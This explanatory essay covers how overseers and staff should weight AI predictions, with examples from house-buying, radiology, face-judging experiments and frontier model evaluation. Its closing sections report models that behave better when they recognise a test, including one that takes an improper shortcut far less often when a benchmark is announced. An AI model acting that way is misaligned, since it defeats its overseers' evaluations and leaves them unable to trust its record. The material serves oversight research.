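When several bidders in an auction estimate the value of the same thing, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. This is called the winner's curse. A company making offers to homeowners can overpay in the same way without any rival bidders, because the owners know things about their houses that its model leaves out. Mind Matters (2021) gives the examples of an awkward layout and a next-door yard full of beer bottles and broken-down cars. Owners of such houses will be pleased with an offer based on the average house, while owners of unusually nice ones will turn it down.

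Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and the model's estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of $20,000. Owners know what their house is worth. Some insist on full value, and others would take $20,000 less for a quick sale.

| The company offers | Owners who insist on full value: share accepting | Average price paid | Owners who would take $20,000 less: share accepting | Average price paid |
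|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 below the estimate | 16% | $410,500 | 50% | $396,000 |
| The estimate | 50% | $416,000 | 84% | $405,800 |
| $20,000 above the estimate | 84% | $425,800 | 98% | $421,100 |

A company that offers $20,000 below its estimate expects to gain $20,000 on every house. On average, it gains only $4,000 on each house it buys from an owner in a hurry and loses $10,500 on each house it buys from other owners. Real owners are less certain of their home's value than this example assumes, which would make these shortfalls smaller.

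The table also shows why a jump in purchases should worry an overseer. Raising offers from $20,000 below the estimate to the estimate itself triples acceptances among owners who insist on full value, but the company overpays by more on each house. According to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024), the investors say that Zillow attributed its surge in purchases to better pricing models and strong demand. More generous offers would have produced the same surge.

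### Picking the best-looking deal

A buyer can also be misled when the seller knows no more than the buyer does. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Their simplest example has three options, all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person choosing expects 0.85 and on average gets zero. With ten equally good options, the top estimate is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, with 100 by 2.5, and with 1,000 by 3.2. Comparing more options makes the winning estimate less reliable, even though the model is no less accurate.

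The overstatement is smaller when the options truly differ in value, because a clearly better option tends to be chosen on merit. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported a programming error in their simulation of this case but found that the pattern still held.

Suppose the true profit margins on houses, after all costs, average 0% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 points. On average, the highest of ten estimates will be about 1.54 × 7.2 = 11.1%.

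Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". With the formula used earlier for the bridge repair, the weight on the estimate is:

Z = 4² / (4² + 6²) = 0.31

expected margin = 0.31 × 11.1% = 3.4%

The chosen houses' true margins will average 3.4%, because the shrunken figure is the average true margin of all houses with that estimate. That average is the same whether or not the other nine houses had lower estimates, so choosing the highest adds no further bias.

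If every estimate has the same error variance, shrinking the estimates changes the margin the buyer should expect but not the ranking of the houses. That can still prevent a bad purchase, since a company that needs a 5% margin would buy if it expected 11.1% and decline if it expected 3.4%. If the error variances differ, shrinking can also change which house ranks first. An estimated margin of 11% on an unusual house, with an error of 8 points, shrinks to 2.2%. An estimate of 8% on an ordinary house, with an error of 3 points, shrinks to 5.1%, so the ordinary house is the better purchase.

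### When shrinkage fails

The correction is only as good as the buyer's knowledge of the errors. A buyer who judged the model by its results on listed houses could easily believe that its errors were half their true size. The table shows what the buyer would then expect from the best-looking of ten houses:

| What the buyer assumes | Z | Expected margin | Actual average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
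| No shrinkage | 1 | 11.1% | 3.4% |
| Errors of 6 points, which is correct | 0.31 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Errors of 3 points | 0.64 | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| Errors of 3 points, with the real spread worked out from the estimates | 0.83 | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Errors of 6 points, but the market falls by 5 points before resale | 0.31 | 3.4% | −1.6% |

In the fourth row, the buyer sees that the estimates vary by 7.2 points, attributes 3 points of that to error and treats the rest as real differences between houses. Underestimating the error therefore does harm in a second way, because error mistaken for real differences makes good deals look more common than they are.

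The last row shows a different failure, in which the buyer has the right error variance for individual houses but a fall in the market moves every margin in the same direction. If the errors on 9,680 houses were independent, they would almost cancel out, leaving the average off by less than a tenth of a point. A five-point error in forecasting the market would remain five points however many houses the company bought. At $400,000 per house, that error would cost about $190 million on one quarter's purchases. Shrinking towards the average margin of past deals doesn't help, since that average comes from the old market.

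Shrinkage also doesn't remove the winner's curse. The 3.4% is the average for all houses with an estimate of 11.1%, including those whose owners would refuse the offer. When an owner accepts, the buyer usually learns something bad about the house. The buyer therefore needs the average for houses with that estimate whose owners accept, which will be lower.

### Overseers who see only the top of the list

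Anyone who sees only an AI system's highest-ranked recommendations is in the house buyer's position. The system might search 1,000 suppliers, drug candidates or investments and present the best three, each with a predicted benefit. Even if its predictions are unbiased across all 1,000, the predictions for those three will usually be too high. The overseer can't tell by how much without knowing how many options the system considered, how much their true benefits differ, how large the system's errors are and whether the developer has already shrunk the predictions.

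An overseer can use a validation record of randomly chosen options to estimate how large the system's errors are, which is needed for shrinkage, but not whether the errors are larger among the options ranked highest. They probably are if the system judges some kinds of option less accurately than others, because options with large errors are the most likely to get extreme estimates. The overseer therefore needs outcomes for past recommendations that went through the same selection, including any choice by a seller or other party. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 150 independent cases are enough to measure the average overstatement to within 1 point.

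Staff should save the prediction they had when they made each decision. If they looked up the Zestimate after a sale, the model might already have adjusted to the price. They should also note how many options the system ranked, because a track record from choosing the best of ten will understate how over-favourable the selected estimate is when the system chooses from 1,000.

A validation record should also include unfinished cases. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in one quarter and sold 3,032, so most of its recent decisions had no outcome yet. The houses that sell first are often those buyers like most, so early results can make the whole group look better than it is. Houses resold in the same few months also share one market, so even thousands of sales provide little evidence of how the company would do in a different market.

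Finally, the overseer should follow up some of the options the company did not take. House buyers can do this easily, since many owners who refuse an offer later sell to someone else at a price that becomes public. If the model's estimates are 4% too high on the houses the company bought and 2% too low on those whose owners refused, the company can directly measure how much selection is costing it. Where outcomes are normally hidden, as with rejected suppliers, the overseer could occasionally try a few lower-ranked options chosen at random.

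Opendoor still buys houses, but an investor can't answer these questions from its headline results. Its revenue fell by 43.7% in a year to $883 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026). Its operating loss grew from 0.8% of revenue to 16.3%, or about $144 million. It used up $723 million in cash, much of which probably went into buying more houses. In November its shares fell 13% the day after it released its third-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026). A company that prices every house correctly can still lose money like this if it sells too few to cover its overheads. To judge the pricing, an investor would need to know, for each month's purchases, the resale prices Opendoor predicted at the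 time, the prices it got and the number of houses still unsold.

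## Radiologists and other people given AI predictions

Zillow's staff could change the model's price before making an offer, and in most organisations a person also makes the final decision about an AI system's output. Working out the correct discount doesn't help if that person applies a different one. Several experiments have measured how much weight people give to AI predictions, and some let us compare it with the weight that the AI's accuracy justified. None of them varied the length of the AI's record, so they don't show how people respond to a thin one. They test the easier task of weighting an AI whose accuracy the researchers knew, and people still made large errors.

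### Chest X-rays with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI system's probabilities for various abnormalities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They then gave their own probability that each abnormality was present and said whether they would follow it up.

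The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgement reached 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements contained information missing from the AI's predictions. Seeing those predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

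The AI's predictions had no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. They helped when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. Extra information can't make people less accurate if they combine it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have combined it wrongly.

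### Underweighting and double counting

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the readings that radiologists made of the same patient with and without the AI. It uses the logarithm of the odds, so that pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying:

log odds with the AI = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log odds without the AI

Someone who gives full weight to both sources has b and d equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 4.7, like the alert in the first screening example. If the two sources are independent, the radiologist should raise the chance to 67%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would raise it only to 42%.

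The second error was that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This does more damage than giving the AI too little weight, because it can move a radiologist's assessment in the wrong direction. Underweighting alone still moves the assessment in the right direction, so any decision that changes as a result changes for the better.

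Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist estimates a 70% chance that it is present, while the AI's estimate is 15%. The AI's figure is above the base rate, so by itself it is weak evidence that the abnormality is present, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist should go up to 79%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image, and it would probably be much higher if the abnormality were as clear as the radiologist thinks, so the radiologist has reason to doubt the 70% estimate.

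If the two are equally accurate, the evidence is normally distributed and their errors have a correlation r, the correct formula is:

log odds = log(base-rate odds) + [log(radiologist's likelihood ratio) + log(AI's likelihood ratio)] / (1 + r)

The radiologist's likelihood ratio is 21, because it raises the odds of an abnormality from 10:90 to 70:30. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a 54% chance of an abnormality. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but gives it only a quarter of its weight goes from 70% to 72%. Underweighting the AI makes the error smaller, but the radiologist still raises an estimate that should have fallen.

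The experiment produced the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average probability, though combining it correctly with their own assessments would have lowered that average. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that overlooking the overlap would move a radiologist's probability in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

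How much radiologists underweight the AI is less certain than whether they do. An alternative model, which assumes they allow for the overlap, gives a weight of 0.53 on the AI but fits the data much worse. Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them became more accurate with the AI. They were reading old cases, with no patient waiting for the result, though paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

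### Moving too far and not far enough

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied a simpler task with many more judgements. A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information someone receives, which here is the AI. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. The AI then labelled the person "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. This gave 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

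The AI was right about 76% of the faces. Participants were right about 62% before the advice and 66% after it, so most would have done better by copying the AI. They kept their original answer 79% of the time.

When they did move, it was mostly because the AI had contradicted a confident view. The table compares their average beliefs with Bayes' rule, using the AI's actual hit and false-alarm rates and assuming that its errors were independent of the participants':

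| Belief that the person is over 21, before the advice | AI's recommendation | Average belief afterwards | Belief under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Participants who were nearly sure changed their estimates far too much, and those who were unsure changed them far too little. They hardly reacted when the AI agreed with them. Once a participant put the chance that someone was over 21 above about 62%, hearing "More likely Over 21" did not change the estimate on average, though Bayes' rule would raise a 70% estimate to 87%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as a reason to stop thinking about the answer, even though it was also evidence that the answer was right.

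Participants' large shifts away from extreme views may have been partly sensible. Someone who is right 62% of the time can rarely justify being 97.5% sure, and the AI's disagreement may have prompted participants to reconsider careless answers. If so, they were correcting their own overconfidence as well as responding to the AI. That would not explain why they changed their views so little when they were unsure, when advice could have helped them most.

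A single weight on the AI, like the 0.26 for radiologists, can't describe this behaviour, because it predicts small changes for people with extreme views. Kovach and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that people treat the recommendation as a minimum. For example, someone who takes "More likely Over 21" to mean at least 72% would move part of the way to 72% if they started at 20%, but wouldn't move if they started at 80%. Under this model, the average participant moved about 34% of the way to the minimum.

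### What disclosing the accuracy changed

Kovach and colleagues told 188 of the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time and more accurate than most people. With every photograph, they also showed this group how often the AI was right about people over 21 and about people under 21. They told the other 189 participants nothing about its accuracy.

The informed group did not give the AI more weight. Its estimated weight on the AI was 0.037 lower than the uninformed group's (standard error 0.034), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher, so disclosure probably did not raise the weight by a useful amount.

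That comparison holds constant what participants believed about the AI's accuracy, so it could miss an effect of disclosure on those beliefs. But the beliefs hardly differed: when asked at the end, the informed group thought the AI had been right 68% of the time and the uninformed group 67%. Both estimates were slightly low, even though the informed group had been told the correct figure.

This suggests that publishing a validation record will not by itself lead readers to give a system the right weight. A reader who learns that a system was right in 76% of cases still has to turn that into a likelihood ratio and combine it with their own view, which the participants did not do. Readers of a record of 18 correct out of 20 would also have to shrink the 90% towards a group mean, and they are unlikely to manage this longer calculation without help.

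Disclosure could still matter where people are badly wrong about a system. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher gave it about 0.034 more weight. If that relationship is causal, correcting a belief that was 20 points too low would add a modest 0.07 or so. Participants who were more confident in their own first answers gave the AI less weight, by almost as much. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is on cases like the present one, and how much its evidence overlaps with their own. An overseer who does the arithmetic and passes on the result still needs a published record.

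### How much weight people give to AI advice

The source of the advice may matter less than people's attachment to their first answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants in a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They then received a recommendation that supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. They gave the recommendation a weight of 0.65 if it came from the city's AI and 0.55 if it came from either of the others.

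These differences are too uncertain to mean much. The 95% interval for enterprise AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79 and overlaps almost entirely with the other two. Averaging the same forecasts another way gives weights of 0.44 for the human expert, 0.41 for personal AI and 0.38 for enterprise AI. The first method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the participant's own forecast. Its higher weights may mean that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when they disagreed with it more, as the participants judging faces did.

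In a later round, participants received unadjusted advice from both AI sources, and their final forecasts missed by 30 units on average. The average of the two recommendations missed by 25, so participants would have done better to use it and ignore their own forecasts. But the researchers wrote the recommendations, so this result shows how people use good advice, not how good such systems are.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, found a larger discount when they reanalysed an experiment on fake news. Participants judged whether a story was true, saw an AI's prediction and the answers of earlier participants, and then gave a final answer. On average, they gave the AI's prediction 0.49 times the weight of their own first impression, although the AI was right 75% of the time and first impressions about 51.5%. On a log-odds scale, these accuracies would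 justify giving the AI's prediction about 18 times the weight of a first impression.

### When people rely on AI too much

About 20% of participants in the fake news experiment gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. By the accuracy figures, they were closer to the right weight than everyone else, although Lu and colleagues describe them as over-weighting the AI. Someone who follows a system that is right 75% of the time will be wrong the other 25%, and those errors alone don't show that they trusted it too much.

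People who give every AI's advice the same weight will underuse accurate systems and rely too much on inaccurate ones. For a person who is right 70% of the time, an AI that is right 60% of the time deserves about half the weight of their own impression. An AI that is right only 55% of the time deserves about a quarter.

Lu and colleagues simulated the second problem in groups of people who answer in turn and can see earlier answers. Each person is right 70% of the time alone, and the AI is right 55% of the time. If people know how weak the AI is, the group settles on the right answer about 77% of the time. If they think it is more accurate than they are, everyone follows it and the group is right only 55% of the time, which is worse than if they had no AI. When people trust a strong AI too little, they lose only the benefit it could have brought.

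Agreement within a group can also make over-reliance on AI harder to notice. In the fake news experiment, groups that saw a wrong AI prediction reached the right answer well under half of the time, compared with about 54% for groups that saw no AI. If an overseer asks five colleagues for a second opinion after they have all seen the AI's prediction, their answers may mostly repeat it. A prediction had as much influence as about six earlier participants' answers when people saw it before forming an impression, compared with three and a half when they saw it afterwards.

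In these experiments, people gave the AI too little weight when it was much more accurate than they were, especially if they were unsure or already agreed with it. They gave it too much weight when it contradicted a confident view or offered an uncertain prediction based on evidence they had already used. Telling staff to trust the AI more would reduce the first error but worsen the second, and telling them to be more sceptical would do the opposite.

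### Combining the judgements by formula

One remedy is to ask the person and the AI separately and combine their answers with a formula. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers did this for image recognition in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021). For each possible answer, they multiplied the AI's probability by how often the person gives their stated answer when that possibility is true, then rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

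Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that an X-ray is abnormal, but a radiologist calls it normal. This radiologist calls 20% of abnormal X-rays normal, and 90% of normal ones:

abnormal: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

normal: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

chance that it is abnormal = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.27) = 34%

On one set of small pictures, people made errors in 4.6% of cases, the AI in 6.1%, and the two combined in 2.9%. On a harder set of blurred or distorted pictures, the rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. Adding the less accurate AI helped because it made different mistakes from the people.

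The formula requires a record for the person as well as for the AI, and that record can be thin too. Kerrigan and colleagues handled this with shrinkage: they first assumed that the person was as accurate as the AI had been on its training data, then updated that assumption with the person's own results. As few as ten pictures with known answers were enough to estimate the formula's inputs. The AI's probabilities also have to be calibrated first, because image models tend to be overconfident.

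The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. This was nearly true for the pictures, but software that used the formula in radiology would repeat the radiologists' second error. In the earlier example, with the radiologist at 70% and the AI at 15%, multiplying the evidence as if it were independent gives 79% when the right answer is 54%.

Agarwal and colleagues got their combined AUROC of 0.88 using a regression that predicted the specialists' verdict from the radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction together. This allowed for overlap between the two, because the weights reflected how much each added to the other. A hospital would need many cases with reliable outcomes to do the same. With only 20 cases, a true correlation of 0.5 between the radiologist's errors and the AI's could be estimated at anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the answer in the example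 would range from 73% down to 44%.

Either formula works only if staff record their own view before they see the AI's prediction. Otherwise the formula counts the AI's evidence twice, once through the AI's prediction and again through the staff's view.

### Splitting the cases or simplifying the output

A hospital can avoid the problem of combining AI predictions with radiologists' judgment by having either the AI or a radiologist decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one type of abnormality. The AI would decide alone when it was confident, and radiologists would decide most of the rest without seeing its prediction. Even if missing the abnormality was extremely harmful, radiologists would be involved in only 51% of cases. The hospital would save about half the cost of their time and make fewer harmful errors than if radiologists read everything.

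This remedy depends on the validation record more than the others do, because nobody would check the AI in the cases it decided. If the AI had been confident in 50 test cases and right in all of them, its true error rate in such cases could still be as high as 6%, by the rule of three. A hospital with a record that short could have radiologists read the confident cases too, without seeing the AI's answer, until it had enough results to stop.

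A simpler change is to make the AI's output less precise. According to Kovach and colleagues, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) showed in *Calibrated Coarsening* that coarse recommendations are the best form of advice for people who update their beliefs in biased ways. The radiology results suggest one reason. Mid-range predictions misled radiologists, and an AI that reported only "probably absent", "probably present" or "no clear view" would not show them those numbers.

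Coarse advice didn't solve the problem for the participants judging faces. They saw only two possible messages and were still 10 points less accurate than the AI. No group in that experiment saw exact probabilities, so exact figures might have worked better or worse. Coarse messages also discard useful information. Participants saw the same message, "More likely Over 21", whether the AI's probability was 51% or 99%.

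### Discounting twice

A developer could also apply the discount before anyone sees the number, so that doctors don't have to do the arithmetic. In the first screening example, the system could display the discounted 20% chance of the condition after an alert, instead of the 32% that its raw record implied. Both figures are above the roughly 17% at which following up becomes worthwhile.

But suppose the doctor has heard that the system is new. Starting from the base rate of 5%, the doctor moves only halfway towards whatever it displays:

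| What the system displays | What the doctor does | Doctor's estimate | Follow up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32%, with no discount | Moves halfway from 5% | 18.5% | Yes |
| 20%, already discounted | Moves halfway from 5% | 12.5% | No |
| 20%, already discounted | Accepts it | 20% | Yes |

With the cruder display, the doctor's habit of discounting the AI's prediction happens to lead to the right decision. The improved display already includes a discount for the thin record, so the decision gets worse when the doctor discounts the prediction again.

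The developer might be tempted to exaggerate instead. A formula from Liu and Sinchaisri shows how far an adviser should overshoot to bring a listener to a chosen target. If a doctor starts at 5% and moves halfway to the displayed probability, the system would have to display 35% to bring the doctor to 20%. A colleague who took the display at face value would be badly misled, and the doctor might trust the system even less after noticing that its probabilities were too high.

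Liu and Sinchaisri tested a related method, in which one adviser's forecast was set to err in the opposite direction from another's so that the errors would cancel out. Participants' average error fell from 30 to 25 units, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers also had to know the true answer to set the forecast, which a real adviser would not know.

It is safer to decide who does the discounting and say so on the screen. The display could state that the 20% already allows for the short record and the base rate, and that the doctor should change it only for information the system lacks, such as something the patient said. Given the effect of disclosing the AI's accuracy in the face experiment, there is little reason to assume that doctors would follow such a note. The hospital should test it by recording each doctor's estimate before and after the display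 appears and comparing both with the outcome. If the final estimates for alerts displayed as 20% average 12%, and about 20% of those patients turn out to have the condition, the doctors are still discounting a number that needed no further discount.

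## Frontier AI models as advisers

Most of the AI systems described so far do one job, such as reading X-rays or predicting where a hurricane will go. A frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may help a company with both a contract and a software fault. Its developer may have tested it on tens of thousands of questions. But few of those questions resemble the company's own, the developer will probably replace the model within months, and the model may have answered differently because it detected a test. An overseer can therefore have a very long test record and still know little about how reliable the model's advice is on the decision at hand.

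### Uneven ability

OpenAI measures how often AI agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a figure of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of task made a bigger difference. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

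The 46% is not an average of the other two figures, because it covers a different period and groups tasks by length. It can still stand in for the group mean of all research tasks in an example. Suppose a team has tried an agent on ten tasks of each type, and it succeeded at 2 of the coding tasks and 6 of the monitoring tasks. The table shows the estimates the team would get by shrinking these scores towards different group means:

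| What the team pools its ten cases with | Serving code, 2 out of 10 | Monitoring, 6 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All research tasks (46%), assuming types differ with a standard deviation of 5 points | 44% | 47% |
| All research tasks (46%), assuming a standard deviation of 20 points | 29% | 55% |
| The same type of task in other teams (25% or 79%), with a standard deviation of 5 points | 24% | 76% |

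In the first row, the team assumes that all research tasks are much alike. That gives its own ten cases a Z of only 0.09, so it concludes that the agent is about equally good at both jobs. A standard deviation of 20 points is more plausible when two types are 54 points apart. The group mean then carries only as much weight as about five cases, and the team's own record counts for more.

Z is low again in the third row, but here that does no harm because other teams' results on the same type of task are a good guide. An overseer should therefore pool results freely across teams or months for one type of task, but very little across types. For a type nobody has tried, the overall record implies a success rate of 46%, give or take 40 points, which is hardly better than having no record.

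Ability can also vary within one type of question. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) looked at 27 web-search questions from GAIA, a test for AI agents. A single run suggested the agent could pass 17 of them, but after repeated runs only about 6 had an estimated pass rate above 90%. Luettgau and colleagues found more consistent results for the models they ran on GAIA. Because these findings differ, an overseer should repeat a sample of questions before assuming that one success predicts the next.

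The same paper compared two models' answers to 80 prompts. Model A did better on 41 of them in a single run, which makes the models look interchangeable. Repeated runs showed that A was reliably better on 23 prompts and B on about 20 others. The comparison wouldn't help a company choose one model for everything, but the company could gain a lot by sending each kind of question to the model that handles it better.

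OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46%, but OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers know the system's weaknesses, and if they keep back the tasks they expect an agent to fail, a company that delegated everything would see a success rate below 46%.

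### When a new version replaces the old one

Suppose a company has checked 1,000 answers from a model and found 900 right. The developer then replaces the model, and the new version gets 16 out of 20 right. The company can discount the old cases with a power prior, as it would a vendor's results from elsewhere. The size of the discount should depend mainly on how much accuracy typically changes from one version to the next.

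If that change has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 1,000 old cases are worth about 35 new ones, and the new version's expected accuracy is 86%. If each version adds another independent change with the same standard deviation, a record from two versions back is worth about 18 new cases, and one from ten versions back is worth fewer than four. Advice on questions such as which drug to develop may take years to prove right or wrong, so nearly all the evidence about it will come from versions that no longer exist.

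The discount should also account for the fact that new versions are usually better. If past replacements raised accuracy by 3 points on average, the old version's 90% record suggests 93% for the new version. A score of 17 out of 20 would then be just enough to make the new version the better choice, even though 85% is lower than 90%. Overseers who ignore the trend will tend to keep old models too long.

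Staff can measure how much versions differ by keeping a private set of cases and running every new version on it. Suppose the old version gets 85 out of 100 right and the new one gets 90, because it corrects eight of the old mistakes but makes three new ones. The five-point gain has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Using a different 100 cases for each version would have raised the standard error to about 4.7 points, so reusing the cases improves precision about as much as doubling their number. The three new mistakes deserve a close look, since staff who have learned to trust the old version on those questions will not expect them.

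A test set stops being useful when new model versions get nearly everything right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure too.

Developers themselves rely on earlier models' records. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, describes the company's update on alignment risk as a "delta", or change from the last assessment. This is efficient if each change is small, but errors add up. If each of nine successive updates could be off by 5 points, independently of the others, the total could easily be off by 15. In discussing the report's biology tests, Mowshowitz doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

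### Tests that the model recognises

In the calculations so far, a longer record on the right kind of task always helps, but it may not if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is reliable everywhere and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a reliable model passes every test. If the other kind of model recognises every test, it passes them all too. Bayes' rule gives:

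odds after the tests = odds before × (chance of this record if the model behaves well only when tested / chance if it is reliable)

= 10:90 × (1 / 1)

The odds stay at 10:90 after ten tests or ten million. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If testers see only what a model does, and the model can respond to signs of a test, then good results can only narrow the possibilities to the models that would behave alike under that test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the same argument. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model that followed the rules perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test and less reliably when the signal was only implied.

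The proof also covers a model that has no intent to deceive but has learned habits from test-like questions that it does not apply elsewhere. Testing remains useful despite this result, because a failed test reveals a real fault.

The deadlock breaks if some tests go unrecognised. Let u be the share of tests that the model does not recognise and f the chance that a model of the second kind fails one of those. Its chance of passing n tests is then (1 − u × f)ⁿ. With f at 20%, the overseer's 10% suspicion changes as follows:

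| Tests passed | Model recognises every test | 4% go unrecognised | 50% go unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 4.7% | under 0.01% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

Tests that the model does not recognise as tests are useful even if they are few, but the relevant record is then much shorter than it looks. If 4% of 500 tests go unrecognised, only 20 are evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. By the rule of three, 20 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. The unrecognised tests are also likely to be the most ordinary-looking, so they may not cover the situations that worry the overseer most.

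### Considering a test and acting on it

In one test that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The figure comes from the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported it in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

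A model can suspect that it is being tested and dismiss the idea, or believe it and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not make that share of the record worthless. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that noticing a test undermines it only if the model behaves differently as a result.

In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

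Suppose that suspecting a test has the same effect as that line, and that each version suspects one in 96% of test runs and never in real use:

Fable 5.2: 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8% in tests, 34% in use

Fable 5.1: 0.96 × 53% + 0.04 × 57% ≈ 53% in tests, 57% in use

The same rate of suspicion makes the newer version look four times better than it is but hardly affects the older one. An overseer who had established that tests of Fable 5.1 were a fair guide to its behaviour would therefore have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single artificial task, so the numbers are only illustrative.

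Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values affect their answers, found that an explicit note about a test greatly reduced bias in almost every model that received it. A company that checked a model for bias with obvious test questions could therefore find much less bias than its staff would encounter. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on models' answers, and earlier experiments in which the direction of the effect varied between models.

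Anthropic has examined whether Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influences its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests, and an AI judge scored them. According to cheema, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that estimate, an overseer can't use the 43% figure to work out how much to discount the model's recommendations.

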